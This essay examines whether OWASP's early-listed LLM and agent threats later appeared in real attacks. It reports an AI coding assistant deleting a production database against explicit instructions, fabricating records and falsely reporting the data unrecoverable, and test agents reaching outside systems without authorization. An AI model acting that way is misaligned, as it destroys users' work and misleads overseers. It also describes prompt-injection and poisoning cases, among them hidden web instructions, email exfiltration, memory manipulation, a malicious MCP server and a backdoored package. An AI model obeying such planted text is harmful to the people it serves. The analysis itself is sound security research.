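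Public USB charging is similar. At the DEF CON security conference in 2011, researchers set up a charging kiosk to show that a public port could take data from a phone, an attack now called juice jacking. The FBI's Denver office was still warning travelers about it in April 2023. The Federal Communications Commission, which had issued its own warning, said it was not aware of any confirmed case. By then, phones had started asking for permission before sharing data. In 2025, researchers at Graz University of Technology found ways to bypass those requests, but no confirmed theft seems to have followed.

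A thief who wants to do this has to tamper with equipment in a public place and then wait for phones to arrive one at a time, while a fraudster in another country can reach thousands of people by text message. More travelers and more valuable phones don't change that comparison much.

Researchers worried for years that someone would put tape on a stop sign to make a self-driving car misread it, but Schulhoff said nobody went to the trouble. He thinks language-model agents are different because attackers can see the consequences immediately.

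The invoice attack is more like SQL injection than like the other warnings, because an outsider can try it on many companies from anywhere with little effort. That is a reason to expect attackers, but these cases can't be used to estimate how likely they are to come, because people remember the cases for how they turned out. A fairer test would be to take every attack that researchers announced in, say, 2010 and count how many were ever used by criminals.

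### A prediction every six months

One objection to this argument is that it can't be proven wrong if nobody says when attackers will come or how much damage they will do. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Miessler calls the present "the quiet before the storm", a claim that no period of quiet, however long, could disprove.

In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and the magazine reported his view that an expensive incident was only a matter of time (Willison, 2025). In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) cited Rehberger's essay and forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He added that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack and it doesn't happen.

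Willison told Lenny's Newsletter that by April 2026 he had been predicting a disaster for three years, which makes about six predictions. In May, he wrote that it still hadn't happened. In August, he said he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

The six misses are evidence against "soon". If he had given each prediction an even chance, and they were independent, the chance of all six failing would have been 1 in 64. He didn't attach probabilities, so nobody can score him that way. The misses are weaker evidence against the payoff condition, because under it attackers could stay away for as long as stealing passwords pays better.

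Rachitsky responded to Willison with the story of the turkey, which is most confident just before Thanksgiving. The story shows that a long period without attacks doesn't prove that none will come. But the same argument could have been made every year since 2011 about juice jacking, the use of public USB chargers to attack phones, and there are still no confirmed cases of it in the wild.

A prediction can also be too easy to confirm. When Rachitsky described an attack on ServiceNow's agents, Schulhoff said it might be the first case he had heard of with actual damage, but the account Rachitsky had read out came from a researcher describing what he himself had managed to do. Schulhoff forecast that real-world harms would start to appear within a year, by December 2026, but he did not say how large they would be.

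He could point to two reports. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites that hid text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, and TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a malicious instruction file. A critic could reply that the security firm behind the second report says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage.

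### A version that could fail

To be refutable, the claim needs a measure of exposure, an amount of harm and a date. For example, a supporter could predict that by the end of 2029 criminals will have stolen at least $1 million in a single publicly documented incident that depended on an agent obeying text planted by an outsider. The prediction would apply only if the share of consumers who let agents into their financial accounts doubles from Menlo's 20% by the end of 2028. The $1 million comes from Willison's remark in April that no attacker had yet stolen that much. The other numbers are arbitrary, and supporters can propose different ones as long as they do so in advance.

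If the share doubles and no such theft comes to light, something besides early adoption was also holding attackers back. Either the systems will have become hard enough to fool, or criminals will still have better ways to make money. A victim might also hide the theft, though a $1 million theft is harder to hide than a $1,000 one. If the share doesn't double, the claim remains untested.

If attackers choose targets by what they can gain, agents that can send money or files should already attract more attempts per user than chatbots that only answer questions. Security companies that monitor both could publish this comparison now, as a first check before 2029. The websites seeking cryptocurrency payments fit the pattern, but they don't show how often attackers target chatbots that only answer questions.

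## What became of threats that were listed early

OWASP's older lists already contain predictions, so supporters of early listing can test their case without waiting until 2029. In October 2023, OWASP published a list of the ten weaknesses it considered most critical in language-model applications, and in December 2025 it published ten for agents. Someone could make these lists look accurate or inaccurate by picking certain entries, so a fair check has to cover all twenty.

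An OWASP entry counts as foresight only if malicious use began after the listing. If attackers were already using the technique, OWASP was recording an existing threat, which is useful but doesn't show that anyone predicted it.

### The ten entries of 2023

OWASP (2023) supported each entry with references. Some describe real events, while others are demonstrations, research papers or design advice. An attack marked "undecided" in the table may or may not have been used maliciously.

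| Entry in October 2023 | Strongest evidence OWASP cited | Malicious use or harm documented by | Delay after listing | Place on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Demonstrations and research | September 2022 (pranks), July 2025 (attempt to destroy data) | None for pranks, 21 months for destruction | 1st |
| Insecure Output Handling | Demonstrations and a flaw in a software library | Undecided | Undecided | 10th |
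| Training Data Poisoning | Tay, the chatbot that users taught to post abuse | 2016 | None | 5th |
| Model Denial of Service | An intrusion at the software company Sourcegraph | August 2023 | None | 6th, as Unbounded Consumption |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A malicious package aimed at PyTorch users | December 2022 | None | 4th |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Samsung's leak of company secrets through ChatGPT | Harm before listing, without an attacker | None | 2nd |
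| Insecure Plugin Design | Demonstrations on ChatGPT plugins | Undecided | Undecided | No separate entry |
| Excessive Agency | A demonstration and design advice | July 2025 (harm without an attacker) | 21 months | 3rd |
| Overreliance | Errors in a news site's AI-written articles | Harm before listing, without an attacker | None | 7th, as Misinformation |
| Model Theft | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model | March 2023 | None | No separate entry |

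Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates an earlier version of the list to May 2023, so counting from then could add five months to the delays.

Attackers or pranksters had already done something that fits each of five of the list's ten entries, so those entries were not forecasts. In September 2022, for example, Twitter users hijacked a remote-work promotion bot by replying to it with new instructions. Wilson later said the risks had been purely theoretical, which doesn't fit his own project's references.

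Most of the early cases had little to do with how a language model works. The PyTorch attacker put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software. The Sourcegraph intruder used a leaked administrator token to change the service's usage limits. Somebody with access to LLaMA put the file online. Only Tay's abusers exploited the way a model learns. OWASP had real incidents for the conventional parts of its list and mostly demonstrations for the AI-specific parts.

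One of the attacks OWASP cited probably wasn't an attack. OWASP wrote that someone had exploited a vulnerable Python library in OpenAI's first data breach, but OpenAI said in March 2023 that a bug in the library had shown some users parts of other people's data, with no intruder involved.

Eight of the ten entries are still on the 2026 list, some under new names. This shows that OWASP's volunteers still take these weaknesses seriously, but it is not independent evidence that attackers use them.

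The two entries that were dropped were not clearly false alarms either. OpenAI retired ChatGPT's plugins in 2024, and the plugin entry was gone by that November's edition. Developers now connect models to tools in other ways, but much of the old advice still applies, such as checking what the model sends to a tool before the tool acts on it.

Model Theft covered several crimes. An intruder could break into a company's servers and copy the model, or an employee could leak it. In both cases the thief takes a file, as with any trade secret. The AI-specific version is to ask a model very many questions and train an imitation on its answers. OWASP pointed out that researchers had done this successfully, though not as an attack, and that the method could not copy a model completely.

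OWASP's 2025 list, reproduced in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), has no separate entry for model theft. OWASP moved copying a model through repeated queries into Unbounded Consumption. Two months after that edition came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The accusation isn't proof, and people disagree about whether this is theft, but the timing is a good reason not to assume that a threat has gone away because its entry was removed.

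### Warnings that came before the attack

The entry on Excessive Agency is the best example of foresight on the 2023 list. OWASP described a personal assistant with access to someone's mailbox. The developer wants it to summarize incoming mail, but her chosen plugin can also send messages. An outsider's email then tricks the model into sending spam from the user's account. The invoice attack is nearly the same, except that its aim is to steal files.

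In June 2025, 20 months later, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that used an instruction hidden in an email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so this was a demonstration on a widely used product, not a theft.

OWASP's advice for the mailbox assistant has held up well. It recommended a plugin that could only read mail, read-only permission from the mail service, or a requirement that the user press "send" herself. OWASP was already warning in October 2023, in its entry on Prompt Injection, that there was no foolproof prevention within the model, whatever Wilson had assumed when the first version appeared.

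Excessive Agency also covers damage that a model does without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the assistant also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP had named excessive permissions and a lack of human approval as causes of this sort of accident.

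OWASP also listed malicious tools early. Its 2023 entry on supply chains described an attacker who offers a flight-search plugin that produces fake links to scam users. In September 2025, 23 months later, the security firm Koi found the first known malicious server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The server, postmark-mcp, copied users' email to an attacker, according to Koi's account, republished by Digitpatrox.

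OWASP was right about the threat, but its earlier advice that developers use only reputable plugins they had tested would not have been enough against postmark-mcp. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent users' emails to the attacker. A developer who followed the advice could have tested an early version, found nothing wrong and installed the malicious update months later.

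The largest supply-chain case came in March 2026. Attackers uploaded two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a program that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, to PyPI, where they stayed for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads. It traces the attack to a stolen publishing token and attributes the theft to an automated bot that needed no human direction after launch. The number of victims is probably much lower than the number of downloads, since automated systems can download the same package many times. The case confirms the supply-chain entry, but the method was similar to one used against PyTorch in 2022, before OWASP had a list for language models.

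### Hidden instructions on live web pages

Prompt injection is the best-measured AI-specific entry. Google searched several monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive, each containing two to three billion pages. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

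False matches are easy to produce. For example, a report on hidden instructions by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has a warning near the top not to follow the commands below or extract text from the images. The warning is apparently meant for AI systems, but a simple search could count it as an attack.

Many of the injections Google found were pranks, such as an invisible request that an assistant change its tone. Some website owners wrote instructions for AI summaries to include useful context or promote their business over others. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

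Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. Several pages contained commands for an AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought such simple commands were unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

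The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The scan also can't show whether any agent read or obeyed the instructions.

Google's finding that attackers are unsophisticated depends partly on its method. Google searched for well-known phrases, which would miss attackers who write their own, as it acknowledges. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is where the invoice attack would be. Google also did not find the published data-theft prompts, and this is stronger evidence because it knew what those looked like.

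Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the study together with one from the security company Forcepoint, said the open web was "slowly but surely" filling up with traps for AI agents. That fairly describes the trend, but someone who read only the headline would not have learned that Google thought most of the people setting the traps were experimenting or joking.

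Unit 42 reports a more purposeful use, its first observed case of hidden text meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Whoever wrote it stood to gain if the model made the wrong decision, and didn't need an agent that could send email or move money.

Nikkei had reported a similar case in July 2025, in which 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. OWASP's 2023 list had described almost the same trick, in which a job applicant hides text in a résumé to make a model recommend her. On this evidence, people have mostly used hidden instructions to influence a model's judgment.

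### Poisoned data and adversarial examples

Researchers warned about data poisoning and adversarial examples long before they warned about prompt injection. There is some evidence of the first two in the wild, but it comes from simpler attacks than most of the research describes.

The best evidence for adversarial examples is still the phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, which got past a detector because the people who made them guessed at what would work. The advertiser Unit 42 described also tried to make an automated system accept something it should reject, in this case with a hidden message. These cases confirm that attackers try to fool classifiers, but not that they use the calculated, imperceptible changes to images that made the field famous.

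In 2023, OWASP cited the chatbot Tay as an example of poisoning, but Tay's abusers only had to talk to it. OWASP also cited a MITRE case study in which someone uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal. Security companies train detectors on such samples, so the altered copies could have misled the detectors, whether or not the uploader intended that.

The evidence for poisoned language models was weaker. In the PoisonGPT project, Mithril Security altered a model to spread a false story and put it on Hugging Face to show it was possible. Other references described ways to tamper with web pages that developers use for training. The broad entry on poisoning was therefore true before OWASP published it. It remains undecided whether a criminal will plant a hidden backdoor in a language model that companies rely on, which is a narrower claim.

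### The ten entries for agents

The threats on OWASP's agentic list have had less time to appear in real attacks, but the list started from more incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues had named no case for four of the entries, and Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 give invented scenarios for those four.

| Entry in December 2025 | OWASP's example | Malicious use or harm | Standing in late 2026 |
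|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak, a demonstration | Malicious text on web pages by November 2025, one month before listing | Attempted before listing |
| Tool Misuse | Amazon Q, a real attempt | July 2025, five months before listing | Attempted before listing |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Scenario: one agent passes a powerful GitHub token to another | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP, a demonstration | September 2025, three months before listing | Used before listing |
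| Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT, a demonstration | A malicious instruction file that a security firm says it stopped in time | Attempted |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Gemini, a demonstration | February 2026, two months after listing | Attempted after listing |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Scenario: a fake agent joins a group and receives its messages | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cascading Failures | Scenario: a false alarm makes defensive agents shut down a network | Undecided | Undecided |
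| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Scenario: an assistant wrongly says it has checked a payment | Undecided | Undecided |
| Rogue Agents | Replit, harm without an attacker | July 2025, and tests in 2026 | Disputed |

The Amazon Q case shows why "attempted" is often a better word than "used". In July 2025, an attacker got a prompt to wipe files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but Amazon said that no customers lost anything.

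The four undecided entries are the four without a named case. OWASP relied most on foresight for these entries, so they would best test its foresight, but they also have the least evidence.

OWASP has since claimed broader evidence for the threats it lists. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition of OWASP's review of agentic security described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category to vulnerability records, vendors' warnings and breach reports. Only the breach reports are direct evidence of attacks. For example, a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker change the agent's environment so that a harmless command the user had approved in advance could run the attacker's code. The flaw is serious, but its discovery doesn't show that anyone exploited it.

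The workflow tool n8n had 57 security advisories and Claude Code had 22, the two highest totals in OWASP's survey. A project may publish many advisories because it is badly made, because many people are examining it, or because its developers are open about what they fix.

Memory poisoning is the only agentic entry with a documented attempt that clearly came after the listing. Some assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, and an attacker who gets a false note stored can influence answers weeks later. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a demonstration in which planted text changed Gemini's stored memory.

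In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to manipulate the memory of people's AI assistants for advertising. They put buttons on their websites that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant followed that instruction, it might recommend the company when the visitor later asked for neutral advice.

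This seems close enough to an attack to count, since the company acts without the user's informed consent and tries to corrupt a tool she relies on, though some readers may see it as aggressive marketing. The buttons are evidence of attempts, but they don't show that any assistant went on to give bad advice. The two-month delay also makes OWASP's foresight look greater than it was, because researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning well before the list came out.

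### Whether harm without an attacker counts

Rogue Agents is the hardest entry to score. According to Sotiropoulos, it covers compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, work together against their owners, copy themselves or take over a company's processes. An outsider may have corrupted the agent, or it may have gone wrong without an attack, as Replit's did.

In 2026, agents that several AI companies were testing reached outside systems without authorization. These events went further than the Replit case, in which the assistant damaged a database it was allowed to use. If they count as confirmation, Rogue Agents is among the threats confirmed most quickly on either list.

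The owners of the outside systems have the best reason to count these incidents. An organization whose computers an agent has entered must find out what the agent reached and change its passwords, whether or not anyone was directing the agent. Help Net Security makes a related point about Replit. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that allowed an accidental deletion, so a company limits both dangers with the same work.

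The objection is that security frameworks help people defend against adversaries, who choose their targets and adapt to defenses, while a misbehaving agent might do neither. If every harmful malfunction counted as confirmation of a security entry, so would a typing error that made a program delete files. Cases of agent misbehavior also would not reach MITRE ATLAS's "realized" level, which requires a threat actor, unless the editors treat the agent itself as one.

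Unlike a typing error, a capable agent can look for another route when something blocks it, so a company has to defend against it much as it would against an intruder. Rogue Agents is therefore a reasonable entry for a security list. The 2026 tests support the entry as recorded harm, or at least unauthorized access, but they do not count as observed exploitation because no outside adversary used the agents.

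The tests also provide little evidence of how likely this is in an ordinary company. AI companies test their most capable models, sometimes on tasks that involve breaking into practice systems, while an office assistant that summarizes mail has different abilities and instructions. The tests do show that agents can exceed their authority. But using them to estimate how often a mail assistant will do so would repeat the mistake that Brito and Watkins criticized, of taking the severity from one kind of event and the likelihood from another.

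### Attacks that the lists missed

The 2023 list did not mention assistants' long-term memory. Few assistants had one at the time, so attackers had little to poison. Editors who reason from a design can only find weaknesses in the parts it contains, and by 2025 the products had changed enough that OWASP needed a separate agentic list. Memory poisoning could loosely be counted as Prompt Injection, but a developer reading that entry in 2023 would not have learned to check what her assistant stored.

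A larger gap is attackers' use of AI as a tool. OWASP (2026) published a non-exhaustive round-up of major incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026. Claw Times counts eight incidents, including a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in late December 2025. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate their search for weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them. They exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data.

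OWASP wrote its lists for people who build AI applications, and the agencies could have suffered this breach without having any AI applications, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction. But a security chief who considers such breaches part of "AI security" would find little about them in either top ten. She would have to prepare for faster and cheaper attacks on her ordinary systems, which other frameworks cover.

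### How broad entries collect confirmations

Claw Times reports that OWASP matched each of the eight incidents to categories on both of its lists, including the Mexican breach, where the attackers used AI as a tool rather than targeting it. If OWASP could find a category for that case, it could probably find one for almost any incident involving AI, so these matches are weak evidence that OWASP predicted anything.

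Overlap between entries makes them even easier to confirm. In OWASP's mapping, prompt injection contributes to six of the ten agentic categories. One hidden instruction that leads an agent to misuse a tool, run a program and leak a file could therefore be evidence for several entries, and a reader who added up the entries would count the same attack more than once.

How broadly a single entry is defined matters even more, and an editor can choose the definition that suits her argument without saying anything false. If "prompt injection" means any text that makes a model follow a stranger's instructions, Twitter users confirmed it in 2022, before OWASP had a list. If it means an attempt to destroy customers' data, the delay was 21 months. If it means a theft of a million dollars, the prediction had not come true by the summer of 2026.

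OWASP's scenarios are a stricter test than its headings because they describe who does what to whom. The malicious plugin scenario has come true, except that the real attack stole email instead of using fake travel links. A close variant of the résumé with hidden praise has also occurred. Researchers have demonstrated an attack much like the one on the mailbox assistant, but no criminal use has been documented. OWASP also imagined someone poisoning a public model that specializes in economic analysis so that it spreads fake news, and whether this has come true is undecided. These results are respectable for predictions from 2023, though four scenarios are too few to give a success rate.

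Contributors to OWASP's 2023 list wrote up 43 threats and voted until ten remained. Judging whether they chose well requires checking what became of the rejected threats as well as the ten they kept. If attackers have since used the rejected threats just as often, the vote did little to identify the likelier ones, even if every threat on the final list has been used. Someone who has the original proposals could score all 43 on how often attackers have used them, preferably without knowing which ones made the list.

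## What OWASP found when it compared expert votes with incident records

For the 2026 edition of its language-model list, OWASP compared its experts' votes with public incident records. Earlier editions had relied on votes alone. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the first time in three years, the volunteers had enough data for it to influence the order.

### About 29 voters and 7,714 records

RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), by Rock Lambros, names the four databases that supplied the records: the CVE list; GitHub Security Advisories and OSV, which cover flaws in open-source software; and AIAAIC, which collects harms and controversies involving AI, largely from public reports. Lambros led the new edition with Wilson, according to Cyber Security News.

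OWASP's volunteers built classifiers, programs that read each record and sorted it by type of threat. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records, or 86%, but the other 1,075 had too little detail. If each sorted record went into one of twelve categories, the average category would hold about 550, and there are almost twice as many unsorted records. The ranking of the categories could change noticeably if many of those unsorted records described the same kind of attack.

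OWASP calls all 7,714 records incidents, but many of them probably had no particular victim. Three of the four databases hold software flaws. A flaw that a researcher finds in a chatbot can get a CVE number even if the vendor fixes it before it harms anyone. The collection is therefore closer to a record of problems found in AI products than to a record of attacks, and much of it would not meet CISA's standard for observed exploitation. The same flaw can also appear several times, because OSV republishes GitHub's advisories and many of those also have CVE numbers, so a fair count requires removing duplicates.

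OWASP credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to the edition, but RockCyber reports that only about 29 practitioners voted in the survey. Both numbers could be right if most contributors wrote or reviewed text without voting. If half of 29 voters had named a threat as a top concern, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, even if OWASP had picked the voters at random from the whole profession.

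OWASP gave the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident records one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the records differed widely, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

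That caution is reasonable, but there are better reasons for it than noise, which should be a smaller problem in 6,639 records than in a survey of 29 people. The bigger problem with the records is bias. Each database overrepresents certain kinds of incidents, and another year of records from the same sources would not correct that. Experts may also know of attacks that their employers never made public, which is a reason to give their votes extra weight.

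### Which entries moved

| Entry on the 2026 list | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1st | 1st | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2nd | 2nd | None |
| Excessive Agency | 6th | 3rd | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3rd | 4th | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4th | 5th | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10th | 6th | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9th | 7th | Up 2 |
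| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7th | 8th | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8th | 9th | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5th | 10th | Down 5 |

Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, Improper Output Handling fell, and the other six entries kept their order relative to one another. Respan's claim that almost everything moved is therefore true of the rank numbers but a little misleading.

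It isn't always clear whether the votes or the incident records changed an entry's rank. Mend.io, a software security company, says practitioners' votes raised Unbounded Consumption, which covers attacks that run up a company's computing bill. Superblocks, a software company, says incident data put the entry higher on the same OWASP list than the vote alone would have. Only the entry's separate rankings in the vote and the records would show which company is right.

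The expert votes matched the incident records on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which Invicti calls the only entry where the two fully agree. Excessive Agency also ranked high in both, and OWASP's leaders took this as a sign that agents are where the damage is happening. In OWASP's announcement, Zenity's Michael Bargury calls Excessive Agency the clearest agreement on the list. Zenity sells security for agents, but companies in other lines of business also report the agreement.

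If you shuffle a list of any length at random, on average one item lands back in its original place, so one exact match is weak evidence that the rankings agree. The agreement about Excessive Agency is some evidence, but agreement across all the categories was weak, with RockCyber reporting a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. Kappa measures how much better two sets of labels agree than chance would predict, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if someone divided the threats equally into high, middle and low groups, two unrelated rankings would put about a third of them in the same group by chance. A kappa of 0.20 would then mean that the rankings matched on about 47%.

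The 90% confidence interval for that kappa runs from -0.16 to 0.57. Lambros points out that the true agreement could be no better than chance, or moderate. The interval is too wide to show that the experts were wrong.

Misinformation had the widest gap, according to both Invicti and Respan. It ranked near the bottom in the expert vote but near the top in the incident records. The entry covers wrong or unsupported output that a person or another program relies on. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If an agent can act on such a report by itself, it may damage a working system.

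OWASP's leaders concluded that practitioners underestimate the danger of misinformation. But Mend.io notes that these failures involve no attacker. Practitioners may have ranked misinformation low because they don't consider it a security problem, even if they know that models often make things up. AIAAIC, however, records harms whether or not anyone intended them. The gap between the votes and the incident records may therefore come from a disagreement about what belongs on a security list, which more incident data would not resolve.

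### How prompt injection stayed first

According to RockCyber, voters ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident records. Eleven other categories had more records. The final list has only nine entries besides prompt injection, so at least two of those categories have no entry of their own.

OWASP may have folded them into existing entries. Respan lists several risks that OWASP absorbed this way. Malicious instructions hidden in images or audio went into Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants went into Improper Output Handling. Prompt injection's twelfth place in the records therefore depends partly on how finely OWASP divided the categories. If the classifiers counted image and audio attacks separately, prompt injection would have ranked lower than it would under its final definition.

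The published weights don't explain how prompt injection kept first place. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, and disclosure was second in both.

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00

A lower score ranks higher, so disclosure would be first. Excessive Agency would also rank above prompt injection if it had placed third in both the votes and the records, for a score of 3.00. Prompt injection would have needed to place fourth or better in the records to rank above disclosure.

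OWASP must have used another method. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan all give the weights but no formula. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which would take into account how far ahead a threat was. Suppose prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 10 in the records, while disclosure scored 65 and 90. Their weighted scores would be 77.5 and 71.25, so prompt injection would stay first. If disclosure had scored 80 in the vote, it would have won with 82.5. Under this rule, prompt injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of disclosure's lead in the records.

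OWASP's editors may instead have made an exception for prompt injection. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between votes and records determined every final ranking, but Invicti says prompt injection kept its place mainly because of the "defense effect", OWASP's explanation for the low number of records. If a formula decided the order, that explanation is only a comment on the result, but if the explanation decided it, OWASP set the records aside for the entry where they conflicted most awkwardly with the expert votes. Without knowing which happened, readers can't tell whether incident data could ever move prompt injection out of first place.

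### The defense effect

OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If criminals send a company 1,000 malicious emails and its defenses stop 990, only ten can become incidents. An editor who counted only those ten might think the defenses were unnecessary, and the company might then remove them.

This does happen with other risks, and some recent models have resisted thousands of attempts to fool them. But it's a poor fit for the databases OWASP used. Better defenses should lower the count in a database of attacks, while working hard on security often raises the count in a database of flaws, because people look for flaws and report what they find. Companies have fought SQL injection for more than twenty years, and new SQL injection flaws still regularly receive CVE numbers.

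Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which is also hard to reconcile with the defense effect. OWASP's explanation could still be right if models still get fooled but the surrounding systems limit the damage. But Excessive Agency ranks near the top in both the votes and the incident records, which would be odd if most companies had limited what their agents can do.

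AI tools showed little sign of strong defenses against prompt injection in the summer of 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, described how Rehberger was publishing a report a day on tools with prompt injection problems, covering ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and others in half a month. These were demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals were getting through. But because one researcher could find weaknesses in so many leading products, it is harder to believe that defenses were what mainly kept prompt injection out of the incident databases.

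### Other reasons for a low count

Lambros thinks the low agreement between votes and records reflects "our categories, not ... our experts", which differs from the explanation in the document he helped to lead. A prompt injection can be hard to record in the CVE list, as with the invoice attack, because there may be no faulty version to name and no patch to issue, and the vendor may deny that anything is broken.

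The databases do include some prompt injection, since Microsoft gave the EchoLeak attack a CVE number. But EchoLeak also disclosed private data, so a classifier that can give each record only one label might label it as data disclosure instead. Even an accurate classifier would do this if instructed to sort records by harm.

Misinformation may rank high in the records because AIAAIC relies on public reports, which favor harms that are easy to notice, as Piao and colleagues pointed out about another incident database. Its rank therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Lambros, even though a false answer is no more like a software bug than a prompt injection is. Prompt injection often fits neither kind of database, because it isn't a distinct enough flaw for the CVE list or a visible enough harm for AIAAIC.

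Victims may also fail to notice the attack. RockCyber points out that companies monitor software for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output. A model that has accepted a malicious instruction may produce none of these and instead give a fluent, confident answer. In the invoice attack, the employee gets her summary as usual. This explains missing reports from victims better than missing reports of flaws, because a researcher can find a flaw in her own test account.

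The simplest explanation for the low incident count is that few criminals have tried the attack. If so, the count is roughly right, and the voters were ranking the attack by its potential harm rather than by past incidents.

Most of these explanations could be partly true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| Defenses stop most attacks | Security logs show many serious attempts, and companies with weak defenses suffer much more often |
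| Few attackers try | Logs show few serious attempts, and even poorly defended companies are mostly unharmed |
| Victims don't notice | Investigators who search old logs find successful attacks that nobody had reported |
| The databases suit other problems | Insurers and incident-response firms have many cases that never reached a public database |
| Classifiers mislabel the records | People who reread a random sample find many more prompt injections than the classifiers did |

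The last prediction is the easiest to test. Reviewers could read 500 of the 6,639 records without seeing the classifiers' labels and write down the method and the harm for each. That would take days, whereas comparing attacks across companies would require logs they rarely share.

The databases and the sorting method seem to best explain OWASP's own count, because three of the four sources record flaws and prompt injection is awkward to record as a flaw. They don't explain why there was no publicly known million-dollar theft by prompt injection up to the summer of 2026, since a theft that large would probably make the news whether or not it fitted a database. More likely explanations are that defenses held, that few serious attackers tried, or that criminals had easier ways to steal.

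### Two explanations that compete

The defense effect conflicts with the argument that attackers will come once AI systems are worth attacking. The defense effect implies that the incident count is low because companies are stopping attackers who are already trying, while the other argument implies that most attackers have stayed away and there has been little to stop. Supporters of early listing sometimes use both arguments, but the more the absence of attackers explains the low count, the less defenses can explain it.

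Both explanations could be true in different places. Criminals might be attacking the best-known assistants and failing, while ignoring thousands of small companies' agents that would be easy to fool. If the defense effect is right, successful attacks should rise soon after a company cuts its defenses. If criminals are waiting for agents to control more money, cutting defenses should change little until they do.

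The ranking could also become impossible to challenge if an editor took a high incident count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that teams are defending against it. OWASP could avoid this by saying in advance what result would lower the entry. For example, it could agree to move prompt injection down if a year of monitoring at a hundred companies with weak defenses found almost no serious attempts.

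Even if OWASP is right about the defenses, and successful attacks are rare at well-defended companies, whether prompt injection deserves first place depends on what the ranking measures. A developer building her first mail assistant has no defenses yet, so she needs to know how bad the threat would be without them. A security chief who already restricts her assistant's permissions needs to know what danger remains. OWASP's explanation supports ranking prompt injection high for the developer but lower for the security chief, and the list gives them both the same order.

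Lambros of RockCyber suggests a way to allocate spending without settling whether the votes or the records are right. He would first fund the threats on which the two agree, then adjust for what a company knows about its own exposure. He doesn't think disagreement over a threat is a reason to prioritize it. That rule alone could lead a company to neglect prompt injection, but he also recommends limiting agents' permissions, which is worth doing whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth.

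### What missing incidents show

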